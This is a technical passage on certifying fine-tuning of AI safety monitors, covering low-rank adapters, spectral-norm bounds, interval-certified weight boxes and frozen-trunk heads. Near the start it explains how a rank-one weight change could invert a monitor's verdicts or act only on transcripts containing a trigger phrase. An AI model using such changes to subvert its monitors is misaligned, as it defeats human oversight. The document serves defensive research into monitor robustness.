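Here e_i is a column with 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Row i becomes w_i + (w_j − w_i) = w_j, and row j becomes w_j − (w_j − w_i) = w_i. All other rows stay the same. The added matrix is one column times one row, so its rank is one.

Suppose the monitor scored a transcript 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", making "yes" 88% likely out of the two. After the exchange, "no" is 88% likely. The same reversal happens on every transcript, so a monitor that had an AUC of 0.95 now has an AUC of 0.05.

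Any test of accuracy would catch this, but it could miss a more careful rank-one change. Suppose the activations have a direction v that is active only when a transcript contains a certain phrase. Adding u vᵀ to a weight matrix then changes nothing on other transcripts, but on those with the phrase it pushes the output in whatever direction u points.

Developers usually put adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices, as Martin and Roger did, and nothing in training favours an exchange of rows. But the example shows that the limit permits one, so a low-rank change to the weights can still be a large change in behaviour.

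### When an adapter can imitate another model

How high would the rank have to be for an adapter to turn one model into any other? Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, answer this first for a simplified network that only multiplies its input by one matrix after another. With two layers, the adapted network differs from the original by

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁) + W₂Δ₁

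Each term on the right has rank at most R if each adapter does, so the whole difference can have rank 2R. With L layers it can have rank RL. Adapters of rank 32 in 32 layers can therefore change the network's overall matrix by rank 1,024, and adapters of rank 128 can turn a network of width 4,096 into any other matrix of that size. (This requires the original matrices to be invertible, which randomly drawn ones nearly always are.)

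For this simplified network, Zeng and Lee also calculate how close adapters can get to the target when their rank is too low to match it exactly. They list the singular values of the difference between the target and the original, which measure its size in each direction, from largest to smallest. The best possible adapters remove the first RL values, and the remaining error equals the next value. If most of the difference lies in a few directions, a low rank is nearly as good as a high one.

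Their next result is for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. An adapter can make such a network match any smaller one exactly if its rank is at least

width × (layers in the target / layers in the frozen network)

With updates of rank 1,024, a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 could imitate any 8-layer network. The proof also relies on training the biases, the constants added at each layer. Some are made so large that the units in their layers never switch off, so those layers behave like the simplified network.

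Zeng and Lee prove that adapters on the attention matrices of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can turn it into any other transformer of the same size if their rank is half the embedding size. The embedding size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. If it is 4,096, the threshold is a rank of 2,048. This is consistent with the simplified case, because attention multiplies its matrices in pairs and the ranks of the two adapters add up.

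Monitors' adapters typically have ranks of 8 to 64, far below the 2,048 that the theorem shows is enough. The theorem doesn't show that lower ranks are too small, so it doesn't establish that these adapters are safe. A rank-32 adapter can't produce most settings of the weights, because it has far fewer parameters than the matrix it changes. But a model doesn't need one particular setting of its weights to be good at hacking. A developer would need to prove that none of the settings the adapter can produce has this ability, and counting dimensions doesn't prove that.

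Zeng and Lee prove that suitable adapters exist, but they do not address whether any training method would produce them or whether the result would work on new data.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Experiments with extremely small adapters give a better idea of what is possible below the threshold. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to go below rank one, which still means training about three million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model. In their method, TinyLoRA, the change to a matrix W is

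W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which W acts most strongly, and each P is a random 2 by 2 matrix. These all stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many weight matrices can share the same numbers. The change to each weight matrix has rank at most two.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training with the same adapters reached only 83% and 84%. The researchers suggest that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that a tiny adapter has no room for them. In their view, a reward carries much less information, all of it about the answer.

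They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Numbers trained | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 16.0 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 16.7 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 20.0 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training all of them. The first and last rows come from an earlier paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gaps. These differences do matter on GSM8K, where the earlier paper reports 88.2% for the untrained model instead of 76%. Measured from 88.2%, the gain from training 13 parameters is only 3.6 points.

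The result also varies between models. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) later reran the method in *How Low Can You Go*, with 10 models and 2,098 training runs. Trained with reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, with 4 trained numbers, and 16.9 points with 256. It gained 28.5 points with an ordinary rank-32 adapter, which has 81 million trained numbers. But Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points with 4 numbers or fewer. The effect therefore replicated, but it was large only in some models.

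Most of Qwen's gain came from abilities it already had. The untrained model gets 43.5% right when its answers are sampled, as in the figures above, but 64.0% when it always picks its most likely next token. Measured the second way, the gain from training four numbers falls from 6.9 points to 0.8.

Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries different values for the few trained numbers and uses a model to predict which ones look promising. With two trained numbers and adapters of the same form and size, reinforcement learning gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 and the search gained 7.1. If a developer trains a small adapter and sees little improvement, another training method might find more within the same limit.

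Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, as much as 26 letters of plain text, so training can't have stored a body of new mathematical knowledge in them. Nearly all of what the trained model knows must come from the base model and the fixed random matrices. But training could still produce dangerous gains by eliciting abilities the base model already has. The storage argument also doesn't apply to ordinary adapters, which are far larger. At two bytes each, the 81 million numbers of the rank-32 adapter take up 162 megabytes, enough space for the text of several hundred books.

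Morris and colleagues found that within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance. A limit tested on a small model may therefore allow more change in a larger one.

### What adapters of rank one have done

An adapter of rank one responds to a single direction in a matrix's input and writes along a single direction in its output. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added one to every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% when all weights were trained. On GPQA, the very hard science test, it rose from 49% to 58%, compared with 59% when all weights were trained. The adapters had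 less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

"Rank one" understates how much the model changed, because the adapter changes 448 matrices, each in its own direction. These changes can add up, as in Zeng and Lee's simplified network. A developer who reports an adapter's rank should also report how many matrices it changes.

The training data may matter more than the rank. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports that, with its rank cut from 16 to 1, an adapter for spatial reasoning problems still solved all 128 problems of one kind and between 196 and 199 out of 200 of another. Accuracy fell when the researchers kept rank 16 but removed the worked solutions from the training data.

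A developer can also adapt a model without changing any of its weight matrices, by training a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activations whatever the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. The paper interprets this as a sign that the base models already had the ability, assuming that a steering vector can only amplify what a model already contains. In the few cases where the vectors did worse than full fine-tuning, adapters made up most of the difference.

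Adapters may work in a similar way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined what trained adapters added to the activations at 20 tokens from the training data and 20 from an unrelated passage. Almost all of these additions lay along the same line, though their size and sign could differ. If an adapter uses only one direction, limiting it to rank one doesn't reduce what it can do.

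These gains were all on the trained task or close to it. For monitors, the bigger concern is that narrow training changes other behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested this with a rank-one adapter on one matrix in one layer. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles to safe payments and another to write code with security flaws, but trained neither to describe itself. They then asked the models questions such as "Is the code you write vulnerable?" and measured how often the answers matched the trained behaviour.

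With the small adapter, the gambling model described itself correctly every time, and the coding model did so 85% of the time. With rank-32 adapters on every matrix in every layer, the figures were 100% and 82%. In a third task, where the model had to manipulate a person into saying a secret word, the small adapter did somewhat worse than the large one, scoring 66% against 72% for one word and 56% against 68% for another.

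Bozoukov and colleagues trained the small adapter in different layers and reported the best one for each task, so a layer chosen at random might do worse. They also multiplied the rank-one product by 256, which a limit on rank alone allows. They did this following earlier evidence that a large multiplier lets rank-one adapters approach the performance of bigger ones.

The change was broad in that training on choices and code altered what the models said about themselves. The models did not gain self-knowledge in general, since the directions for the two tasks were almost unrelated and neither worked for the other task. Bozoukov and colleagues still consider the change a risk, because a model that can describe its own behaviour may be better able to hide its abilities in a test. A monitor trained to recognise hacking might also learn to describe itself in ways nobody intended.

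Broad losses can occur at rank one too. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) trained adapters on one task at a time and measured the change in average accuracy over 11 tasks. At rank one, training on GSM8K changed the average only slightly, by −5 to +1 points. Training on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations with toxic messages that is closer to a monitor's work, lowered it by 7 to 34 points, and training on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, lowered it by 45 to 67. At rank 8, the losses were 7 to 23 points for ToxicChat and 36 to 73 for JailbreakBench, so the lower rank did not reliably reduce the loss on other tasks.

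### Limiting the size of the change

Rank doesn't restrict how far a change can push the output, but spectral norm does. We can split any input x into components along the perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on that the change ΔW stretches by σ₁, σ₂ and so on, with σ₁ the largest. Then

|ΔW x|² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + … ≤ σ₁² |x|²

and so

|ΔW x| ≤ σ₁ |x|

Adapting a weight matrix changes its output by at most the spectral norm of the weight change times the length of the input. This bound holds for every input, including one an attacker has chosen.

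Suppose that training changes only the last matrix, the one whose rows we exchanged above, and that the spectral norm of the change is 0.01. Language models normally rescale the activations before this matrix, so 4,096 activations of typical size 1 form a vector of length √4,096, or 64. The change can then move the vector of token scores by at most 0.01 × 64, or 0.64, and the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" by at most √2 × 0.64, or 0.91. A gap of 0.91 corresponds to odds of 71 to 29, so no change of this size can reverse a verdict that the base model prefers with more than 71% confidence.

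The same cap would prevent swapping two rows. If the rows are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix added to the weights to swap them has a spectral norm of 2, which is 200 times the cap.

We can also turn the cap into a limit on KL divergence. If training changes the difference between any two token scores by at most d, Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence at that token to d²/8. When d is 0.91, the limit is 0.10 nats per token, or about 100 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is too loose to be useful. Limiting the total to 0.02 nats per response would require a spectral norm of at most 0.00014. That limit would hold for every possible prompt, which measurements on held-out text cannot guarantee.

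But the monitor could hardly learn anything under that cap. The gap between the "yes" and "no" logits could change by at most 0.013, so where the base model was undecided, the probability of "yes" could rise only from 50% to 50.3%. The developer could avoid this by capping the rows for all other tokens and leaving the two verdict rows uncapped, but would then have no guarantee about when the model writes those two words.

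### Why the guarantee fails in a deep model

Martin and Roger's adapters, like most, change matrices in every layer. Later layers then process activations that the changes in earlier layers have already shifted, and may magnify the shift. A transformer layer with input x outputs x + f(x). Even if f never increases the difference between two inputs, the layer can double it, because x and f(x) can each contribute the full difference.

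Let ε be the most that the weight change in any one layer adds to the difference. The difference after the first layer is at most ε. After the second it is at most 2ε + ε, or 3ε, after the third 7ε, and after 32 layers

(2³² − 1) ε ≈ 4.3 billion × ε

If ε is 0.64, as in the example above, the bound is 2.7 billion, while the activations may have a length of only 64. To lower the bound to 0.64, the developer would have to keep ε below about 0.00000000015, which is smaller than ordinary rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

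The bound depends almost entirely on how much each layer can amplify a difference in its input. With a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the bound would be about 200 × ε, which might be useful. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest such factor over all pairs of inputs. Attention in standard transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant if the activation vectors can be arbitrarily large.

A small example shows why. Suppose a token with the number q looks at two other tokens, with the numbers s and −s. Attention gives them weights in proportion to exp(qs) and exp(−qs), then takes the weighted average of their numbers:

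output = s × (exp(qs) − exp(−qs)) / (exp(qs) + exp(−qs))

If q is zero, the token gives equal weight to two very different neighbours, and the output is zero. Near that point, a small change in q shifts weight towards one neighbour and changes the output by about s² times the change in q. The factor is 100 if s is 10, and 10,000 if s is 100.

Rescaling the activations limits s, but it creates a similar problem. To bring a vector of length 0.01 up to length 64, the model multiplies it by 6,400, which multiplies any difference in the vector by the same amount. Software normally adds a small constant to the divisor so that this factor can't grow without limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) notes that one official implementation sets the constant to zero when it rescales the vectors that attention compares, which may make any bound impossible.

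The same paper describes how to train transformers that do have a known limit. After each update, the method reduces any singular value of a weight matrix that exceeds a chosen maximum. The paper proves that this keeps the matrices within bounds when training uses Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm. It offers no such proof for AdamW, a very common alternative that doesn't control the size of its updates in the same way. With these methods, the researchers trained models of 145 million parameters to competitive performance without the usual rescaling steps.

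This is a promising start, but the models are about a fiftieth of the size of Martin and Roger's smallest. A developer would also need a base model trained this way from the start, since a cap on the adapter doesn't change how strongly the frozen layers magnify a difference. A known Lipschitz constant can also still be large. If every layer may double a difference, the product over 32 layers is the same as before.

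Real adapters are unlikely to reach the bound of 4.3 billion, because it assumes that every layer stretches the difference as much as possible, and in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Methods that try to certify a region of weights aim to calculate tighter bounds for a given model. Without a tighter bound, the size of the weight change provides only fairly weak evidence about behaviour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit network, the spectral norm of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than forward KL did.

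### Do small adapters forget less?

A limit on rank or weight size may help preserve what the base model could do, though it doesn't guarantee this. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning. After training to follow programming instructions, models with rank-64 adapters averaged 0.509 on tests of earlier abilities, compared with 0.414 for fully fine-tuned models. The adapters typically also learned less of the new subject.

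Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found the same trade-off when they compared adapters of different rank. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa, and measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always divides its probability equally among 14 tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 14. As the rank rose from 4 to 512, perplexity on the training mixture fell from 6.10 to 4.38, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 13.62 to 15.53, which is 0.13 nats more loss per token.

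They also asked how much of the permitted rank an adapter uses. If a change has singular values 8, 1 and 1, its rank is three, but most of it lies in one direction. Effective rank takes this into account. We divide the singular values by their sum, which gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, calculate the entropy of these shares, and raise e to that power:

effective rank = exp(−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.9

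If all three singular values were equal, the effective rank would be exactly 3.

Adapters with a configured rank of 256 had an effective rank of 145. At a configured rank of 512, the effective rank was 265, and at 896, the highest possible rank for these matrices, it was 361. So the higher the configured rank, the less accurately it reflects the actual change. A developer who has the adapter can compute the effective rank and report both ranks.

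Sawada and Goyal found that raising the effective rank can reduce forgetting when the configured rank is held fixed. They added a term to the loss that rewards adapters for spreading their change evenly over the available directions. At rank 896, this raised the effective rank from 361 to 888 and lowered the perplexity on Wikipedia from 19.6 to 14.6. The adapters also fitted the training mixture better. At rank 4, the same term made little difference to forgetting. A change concentrated in a few directions can therefore do more damage than one spread over many.

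A limit on size also reduced forgetting. In the same setting, Sawada and Goyal capped the adapters' spectral norm, and perplexity on Wikipedia was 15.7 instead of 19.6, again with a better fit to the training mixture. When they trained only on Hausa, the benefit was smaller, 20.1 instead of 21.1, and the fit was slightly worse. The cap also raised the effective rank, so they can't tell whether the smaller norm or the higher rank reduced forgetting. Perplexity is also an indirect measure, since a model can predict Wikipedia slightly worse without losing an ability that a monitor needs.

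The smallest adapters in these experiments caused the least forgetting. With TinyLoRA and two similar methods, perplexity on Wikipedia stayed between 13.0 and 13.2, but the models hardly learned the new material, with a perplexity of 9.7 to 11.5 on the training mixture. Sawada and Goyal used supervised training, whereas Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA with reinforcement learning and raised a model's mathematics scores. How much a small adapter can change a model depends on the training method, so a size limit that looks strict under supervised training may be loose under reinforcement learning.

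## Can a region of weights be certified in advance?

A developer can calculate how a particular model behaves on particular inputs for every setting of its weights within a region around the base model, rather than assuming the worst case at every layer, as a plain norm bound does. If the whole region passes a test, the developer knows before training begins that the model will still pass as long as its weights stay inside the region. Researchers have done this for small networks and for a single layer on top of a frozen language model. In nearly all of this work, the test is whether the model keeps an ability it already has.

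### From a property to a box of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a property and a threshold. For a monitor, the property might be its error rate on transcripts of known attacks, and the threshold might be 10%. They then look for a region T of weight settings that contains the base model and satisfies

average error of θ′ ≤ 10%, for every θ′ in T

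Here θ′ is one complete setting of the weights, and the average is taken over the whole distribution of transcripts. If the base model misses the threshold, no such region exists. If it meets the threshold, the base model alone counts as a region, but a region of one point allows no training. The goal is therefore to find as large a region as possible.

Regions of arbitrary shape are too hard to search, so the method uses boxes, which give every weight its own lower and upper limit. The search widens the box and applies a growing penalty whenever the worst error inside it exceeds the threshold. Accuracy is hard to optimise because it jumps when an answer flips, so the search uses the probability of the right answer instead, though the final certificate still applies to accuracy.

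The largest box isn't always the most useful. In one reported run, the search kept widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needed seemed to stay almost fixed. The method therefore saves boxes during the search and later selects one that suits the new task.

A developer can easily keep a model inside the box by checking the weights after every training step and moving any that have left their limits back to the nearest limit. For example, if a weight has limits of 0.9 and 1.1 and a step moves it to 1.4, the developer sets it back to 1.1. This preserves the guarantee for any training method and any data, including data chosen by an attacker. It also prevents small losses from adding up over successive updates, because every later version stays in the same box. However, the monitor isn't guaranteed to be able to learn its new task within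 those limits.

### Interval propagation through one neuron

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that a region of weights by itself gives a guarantee only about the weights. To guarantee anything about errors, the developer has to know what every model in the region would output. Interval propagation computes this in a single pass by replacing each number with a range. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already used it to limit forgetting.

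Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 2, with weights 1 and −0.5. Its output is 3 − 1 = 2. Now let each weight move by up to 0.1 in either direction:

3 × [0.9, 1.1] = [2.7, 3.3]

2 × [−0.6, −0.4] = [−1.2, −0.8]

sum = [1.5, 2.5]

Every model in the box gives an output between 1.5 and 2.5. A ReLU leaves this range unchanged because every value in it is positive. The next neuron multiplies the output by a weight of 1, which may also move by 0.1 in either direction. The product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, here from 1.35 to 2.75.

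If the monitor flags a transcript whenever this last number exceeds 1, then every model in the box flags this transcript. With a leeway of 0.2 for each weight, the final range would be 0.8 to 3.6, and the developer could no longer be sure that every model flags it. If all three weights get the same leeway, the largest that still guarantees a flag is about 0.16.

For a model that chooses between several answers, the developer compares the lowest possible score of the right answer with the highest possible score of each other answer. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the right answer's lowest score is above all the others' highest scores. Calculating it takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

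Every box the method accepts meets the threshold on the test inputs, but it may reject some boxes that also meet it. One reason is that it looks for the worst weights separately for each input. It counts two transcripts as failures if each has some setting of the weights that spoils its verdict, even if no single setting spoils both.

### Allowing for a finite sample

The threshold applies to the whole distribution, while the developer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives the slack needed for an average of numbers between 0 and 1:

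slack = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where N is the number of samples and β the accepted risk of error. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, this is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee a true accuracy of 90%, the developer therefore needs a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample.

One correction covers every model in the box, because it applies to the worst case for each sample. But it requires random samples from the right distribution that were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data, although their algorithm as written uses the same dataset to train the model and to search for the box. A developer who follows that algorithm should calculate the final certificate on fresh samples.

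Saving several boxes adds to the slack. In the language-model experiments, the search ran for up to 700 steps and saved a box every 20 steps, giving up to 35 boxes. A developer with 1,000 samples would need 5.7 points of slack to have 95% confidence in all 35 certificates at once.

### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of tasks, and in three of them most of the model stayed frozen.

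| Experiment | Frozen part | Part trained inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST: handwritten digits, two at a time | None | A small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| Split-CIFAR: photographs, two classes at a time | An image network, after the first task | Its final classifier |
| Hate speech in six datasets | A language model that turns text into a list of numbers | One linear layer |
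| Sentiment in eight languages | A similar language model | One linear layer |

For Split-CIFAR, the main text describes the trained part as the final linear layer, while the appendix describes a classifier with several layers.

They report the certified and actual accuracies for these experiments only in charts. On Split-MNIST, the method was competitive with ordinary ways of reducing forgetting when the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, though accuracy fell for every method as they added tasks. In a version of Split-CIFAR where the network only had to tell animals from other things, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, but its certified accuracy was lower than the alternatives' actual accuracy. This is expected because the certificate covers the worst model in the box, which training rarely produces.

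For hate speech, they first trained the linear layer on the Jigsaw dataset and certified a minimum balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless comments) for a box around its weights. They then trained the layer further on each of the other five datasets. They describe the certified minimum as non-trivial and often high enough to guarantee that the layer kept substantial accuracy on Jigsaw. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly lower than without the box. The results for sentiment were similar.

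Balanced accuracy needs more slack than ordinary accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, each hateful comment counts nine times as much as a harmless one, and the slack at 95% confidence rises from 3.9 to about 6.5 points.

The box can make learning much harder. On the hardest version of Split-MNIST, average accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a small sample of the second task to find the weights that mattered for it and let only those change. Without such a sample, the best result was 39%. A monitor's developer usually knows what the next round of training will be about, so they could shape the box this way.

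The language-model experiments are the closest to monitoring, but they updated only a small classifier, similar to a probe, on top of a frozen model. They show that a developer can certify updates to such a classifier. They don't show whether anyone could certify a LoRA adapter inside the model.

### Why the ranges grow with depth and width

Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, and each weight is either 1/64 or −1/64. If every input may be off by 0.01, the output may be off by

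4,096 × (1/64) × 0.01 = 0.64

which is 64 times as much. Random errors would largely cancel and change the output by only about 0.01. Interval propagation can't use this cancellation because it lets every number take its worst value independently. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) names this assumption of independence as a source of significant error in interval methods. After three such layers the factor is 262,144, whereas the norm bound with a factor of two per layer gives eight.

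A change to an early weight passes through all the later layers, so the search can let that weight vary only slightly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a sufficiently deep network, the early layers would become almost frozen and most of the freedom to change weights would be in the last layers. They say useful guarantees for large models will require careful design.

Boxes are also awkward to use with LoRA adapters. If a developer clips the individual numbers in the product AB, the result usually no longer has low rank. The developer could limit the numbers in A and B instead, but would then have to propagate ranges through an extra multiplication at every adapter.

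Even a perfect calculation would certify only one property on one distribution. A box of weights certified to preserve accuracy on transcripts of known attacks may contain models that can no longer follow a revised policy. The developer can certify a second property and keep the weights where the two boxes overlap, but each added property leaves less room for training.

### Certifying an upper limit

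The definition would also allow a ceiling on an ability, such as a model answering at most 40% of dangerous chemistry questions correctly. The developer would count a question as failed only if the right answer's highest possible score was below the lowest possible score of some wrong answer. If the ranges of possible scores were loose, nearly every question would look answerable, and the certified ceiling would approach 100%.

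Ruling out hacking would be harder still. An attack may take thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, so the calculation would have to cover every text that any model in the box might write.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified no such ceiling. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) came nearest in *SafeAdapt*, using the same kind of box for small networks that learn to move around a grid. In one game, the network has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They listed every position next to a hole and certified that no model in the box would step into one. If two moves are safe, for example, it is enough that their probabilities add up to more than two thirds. At least one of them must then have a probability above one third, while the unsafe moves total less than one third, so the network's most probable move is safe.

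They then trained the network on a lake with holes in different places. With the box, it solved the new lake and stayed safe on the old one in all ten runs. Without the box, it stayed safe on the old lake in one run of ten, or in six of ten when training penalized changes to important weights.

This is a certified upper limit of zero on the network's behaviour, not on its capabilities. It also depends on a complete list of dangerous situations, which is easy to make for a grid of 16 squares and impossible for the prompts a language model might receive. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* proposes a certificate for language models that also limits behaviour rather than capabilities. It bounds a model's behaviour outside an intended domain even under attack, such as when someone tries to make a customer support bot discuss something else.

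### The chance of forgetting one fact

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) worked with whole language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Instead of certifying every possible update, they tried to bound the probability that one kind of training makes a model forget a given fact.

In most of their experiments, they taught a model 320 invented facts, chose 64 of them to protect, and then trained rank-8 adapters on 128 new facts. In the others, they protected true facts that the model already knew and trained it on false statements about other subjects. Each fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable of three wrong answers. They checked the margins every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was below zero at any check.

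They first do one complete training run for reference. Then they repeat parts of it with the same data in the same order, but nudge the weights slightly at some step and measure how much the margin changes later. These measurements show how sensitive the margin is to the random order of the training data. The bound is

chance of forgetting ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

where a is how far the margin stays above a boundary just over zero during the reference run, V is the estimated variance that the random order adds to the margin, and c is the most that a single step can move it. R measures how much the margin's sensitivity changes during the run. The calculation uses the sensitivities for the end of the run throughout, and R allows for the error this causes earlier.

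Suppose a is 1, V is 0.05 and c is 0.1. If the sensitivity never changes, R is zero and the bound is 0.25%. If R is 0.2, the bound is 1.5%, and if R is 0.6, it is 28%. Su and Zhang certify a fact if its bound is below 5%. When R is as large as a, they cannot certify any fact with the complete bound.

They also tested a simplified version that sets R to zero, and a stricter one that does the same but uses the worst-case variance instead of the estimated variance. The tests covered 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. In nearly all of them, they repeated the training 32 times with the data in different orders. A bound failed in a condition if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed.

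| Bound | Facts certified | Conditions in which it failed | Times a model forgot a certified fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified (R = 0) | 81.0% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 |
| Complete | 23.8% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 |
| Worst-case variance | 17.3% | 0 | 0 in 24,688 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, and R was at least as large as a for all of them. Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing some of the results, so they preregistered two more tests with 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all 43. The simplified bound failed on only three facts. R was again at least as large as a for all three, but three failures are too few to confirm the pattern.

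A single condition is a weak test because, with 32 runs, a model would have to forget a fact that has a 5% bound at least eight times before the result counted as a failure. The pooled figures are stronger evidence, since the complete bound allowed about 131 cases of forgetting and there were none.

The proof covers a linear approximation of the margin. It would cover the model only if the true margin stayed within a known distance of the approximation throughout the run, an assumption Su and Zhang have not verified. Their bound is therefore evidence about the model rather than a guarantee.

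### Why accurate local predictions failed

The approximation looked very accurate when Su and Zhang tested it on small nudges they had not used to build it. At the lowest learning rate, the correlation between predicted and measured changes in the margin was between 0.974 and 0.998. But all five preregistered predictions about forgetting that they based on it failed on new data. One statistic, meant to rank facts by prediction error, had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking at first and 0.08 on new facts.

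The reason is that every run moves the weights outside the region where the approximation had been checked. In the smallest model, that region covered weight changes of up to 0.08. Forgetting a fact takes a change of about 1.4, roughly 18 times as large, and the randomness of a 40-step run alone adds up to about 0.77. Accuracy inside such a region, however high, also provably doesn't determine what happens outside it, because two systems can agree perfectly within the region and behave differently beyond it. On the facts where the simplified bound failed, the margin's variation between runs was a median of 14.6 times what the approximation predicted.

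For a developer who trains one monitor, the method has little advantage over testing the monitor after training. It requires a full reference run, and the nudges typically take as much compute as another 38 runs of 40 steps. Su and Zhang recommend it for cases where many people will run the same update from the same starting point. Their runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps. At eight examples per step, a 40-step run covers 320 examples, whereas Martin and Roger trained on 42,000. Su and Zhang also used plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights in direct proportion to the gradient. With Adam, a more common method, the effects of the nudges stopped being proportional to their size after about ten steps.

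Su and Zhang tested the same inequality only for losses, but in principle it could also bound a gain, meaning the chance that a margin that starts below zero rises above it.

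## What does a frozen model with a separate output head guarantee?

If the certified region contains only the base model, a developer can't change the model's weights without leaving the region, but can still train a separate component. If all the training goes into an output-only head, which turns the trunk's activations into a score, the model generates text with exactly the same probabilities as before for every prompt. The developer can establish this by checking a few facts about the software, without testing the model's behaviour. The guarantee covers only the text, not the head's verdicts, which can still be wrong and are often less accurate than those of a larger classifier.

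### Why the text can't change

Let x be everything the model has read and written so far. The trunk computes its final activations h(x) from x and its fixed weights. A fixed output matrix U then turns them into a probability for every possible next token:

p(next token | x) = softmax(U h(x))

Softmax is the function that converts a list of token scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Meanwhile the head computes

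score = g(a(x))

where a(x) stands for the activations of whichever layers the head reads. Training changes g, and g doesn't appear in the formula for p. Once the model has picked a token, that token becomes part of x and the same argument applies to the next one, so whole responses keep their probabilities too. Every ratio inside the KL divergence is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The divergence is therefore zero in both directions, and so is the total variation.

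This is true of untested prompts, including rare ones and ones an attacker has chosen. Unlike a small KL divergence, it also covers later training, because two models with identical weights would respond identically to the same further training. If the examiners fine-tuned the base model to see whether dangerous abilities would emerge, their result applies to the trunk without adjustment, along with any mistakes they made.

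### What the developer has to check

The argument holds only if the weights stay the same. A developer can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the weights from before and after training the head. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. The check is useful even when the training code is supposed to leave the trunk alone, because some software applies weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step, even to weights whose gradient is zero. The developer should also hash the output matrix and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and should hash the copy that the server has loaded, because a server may round the weights or load the wrong file.

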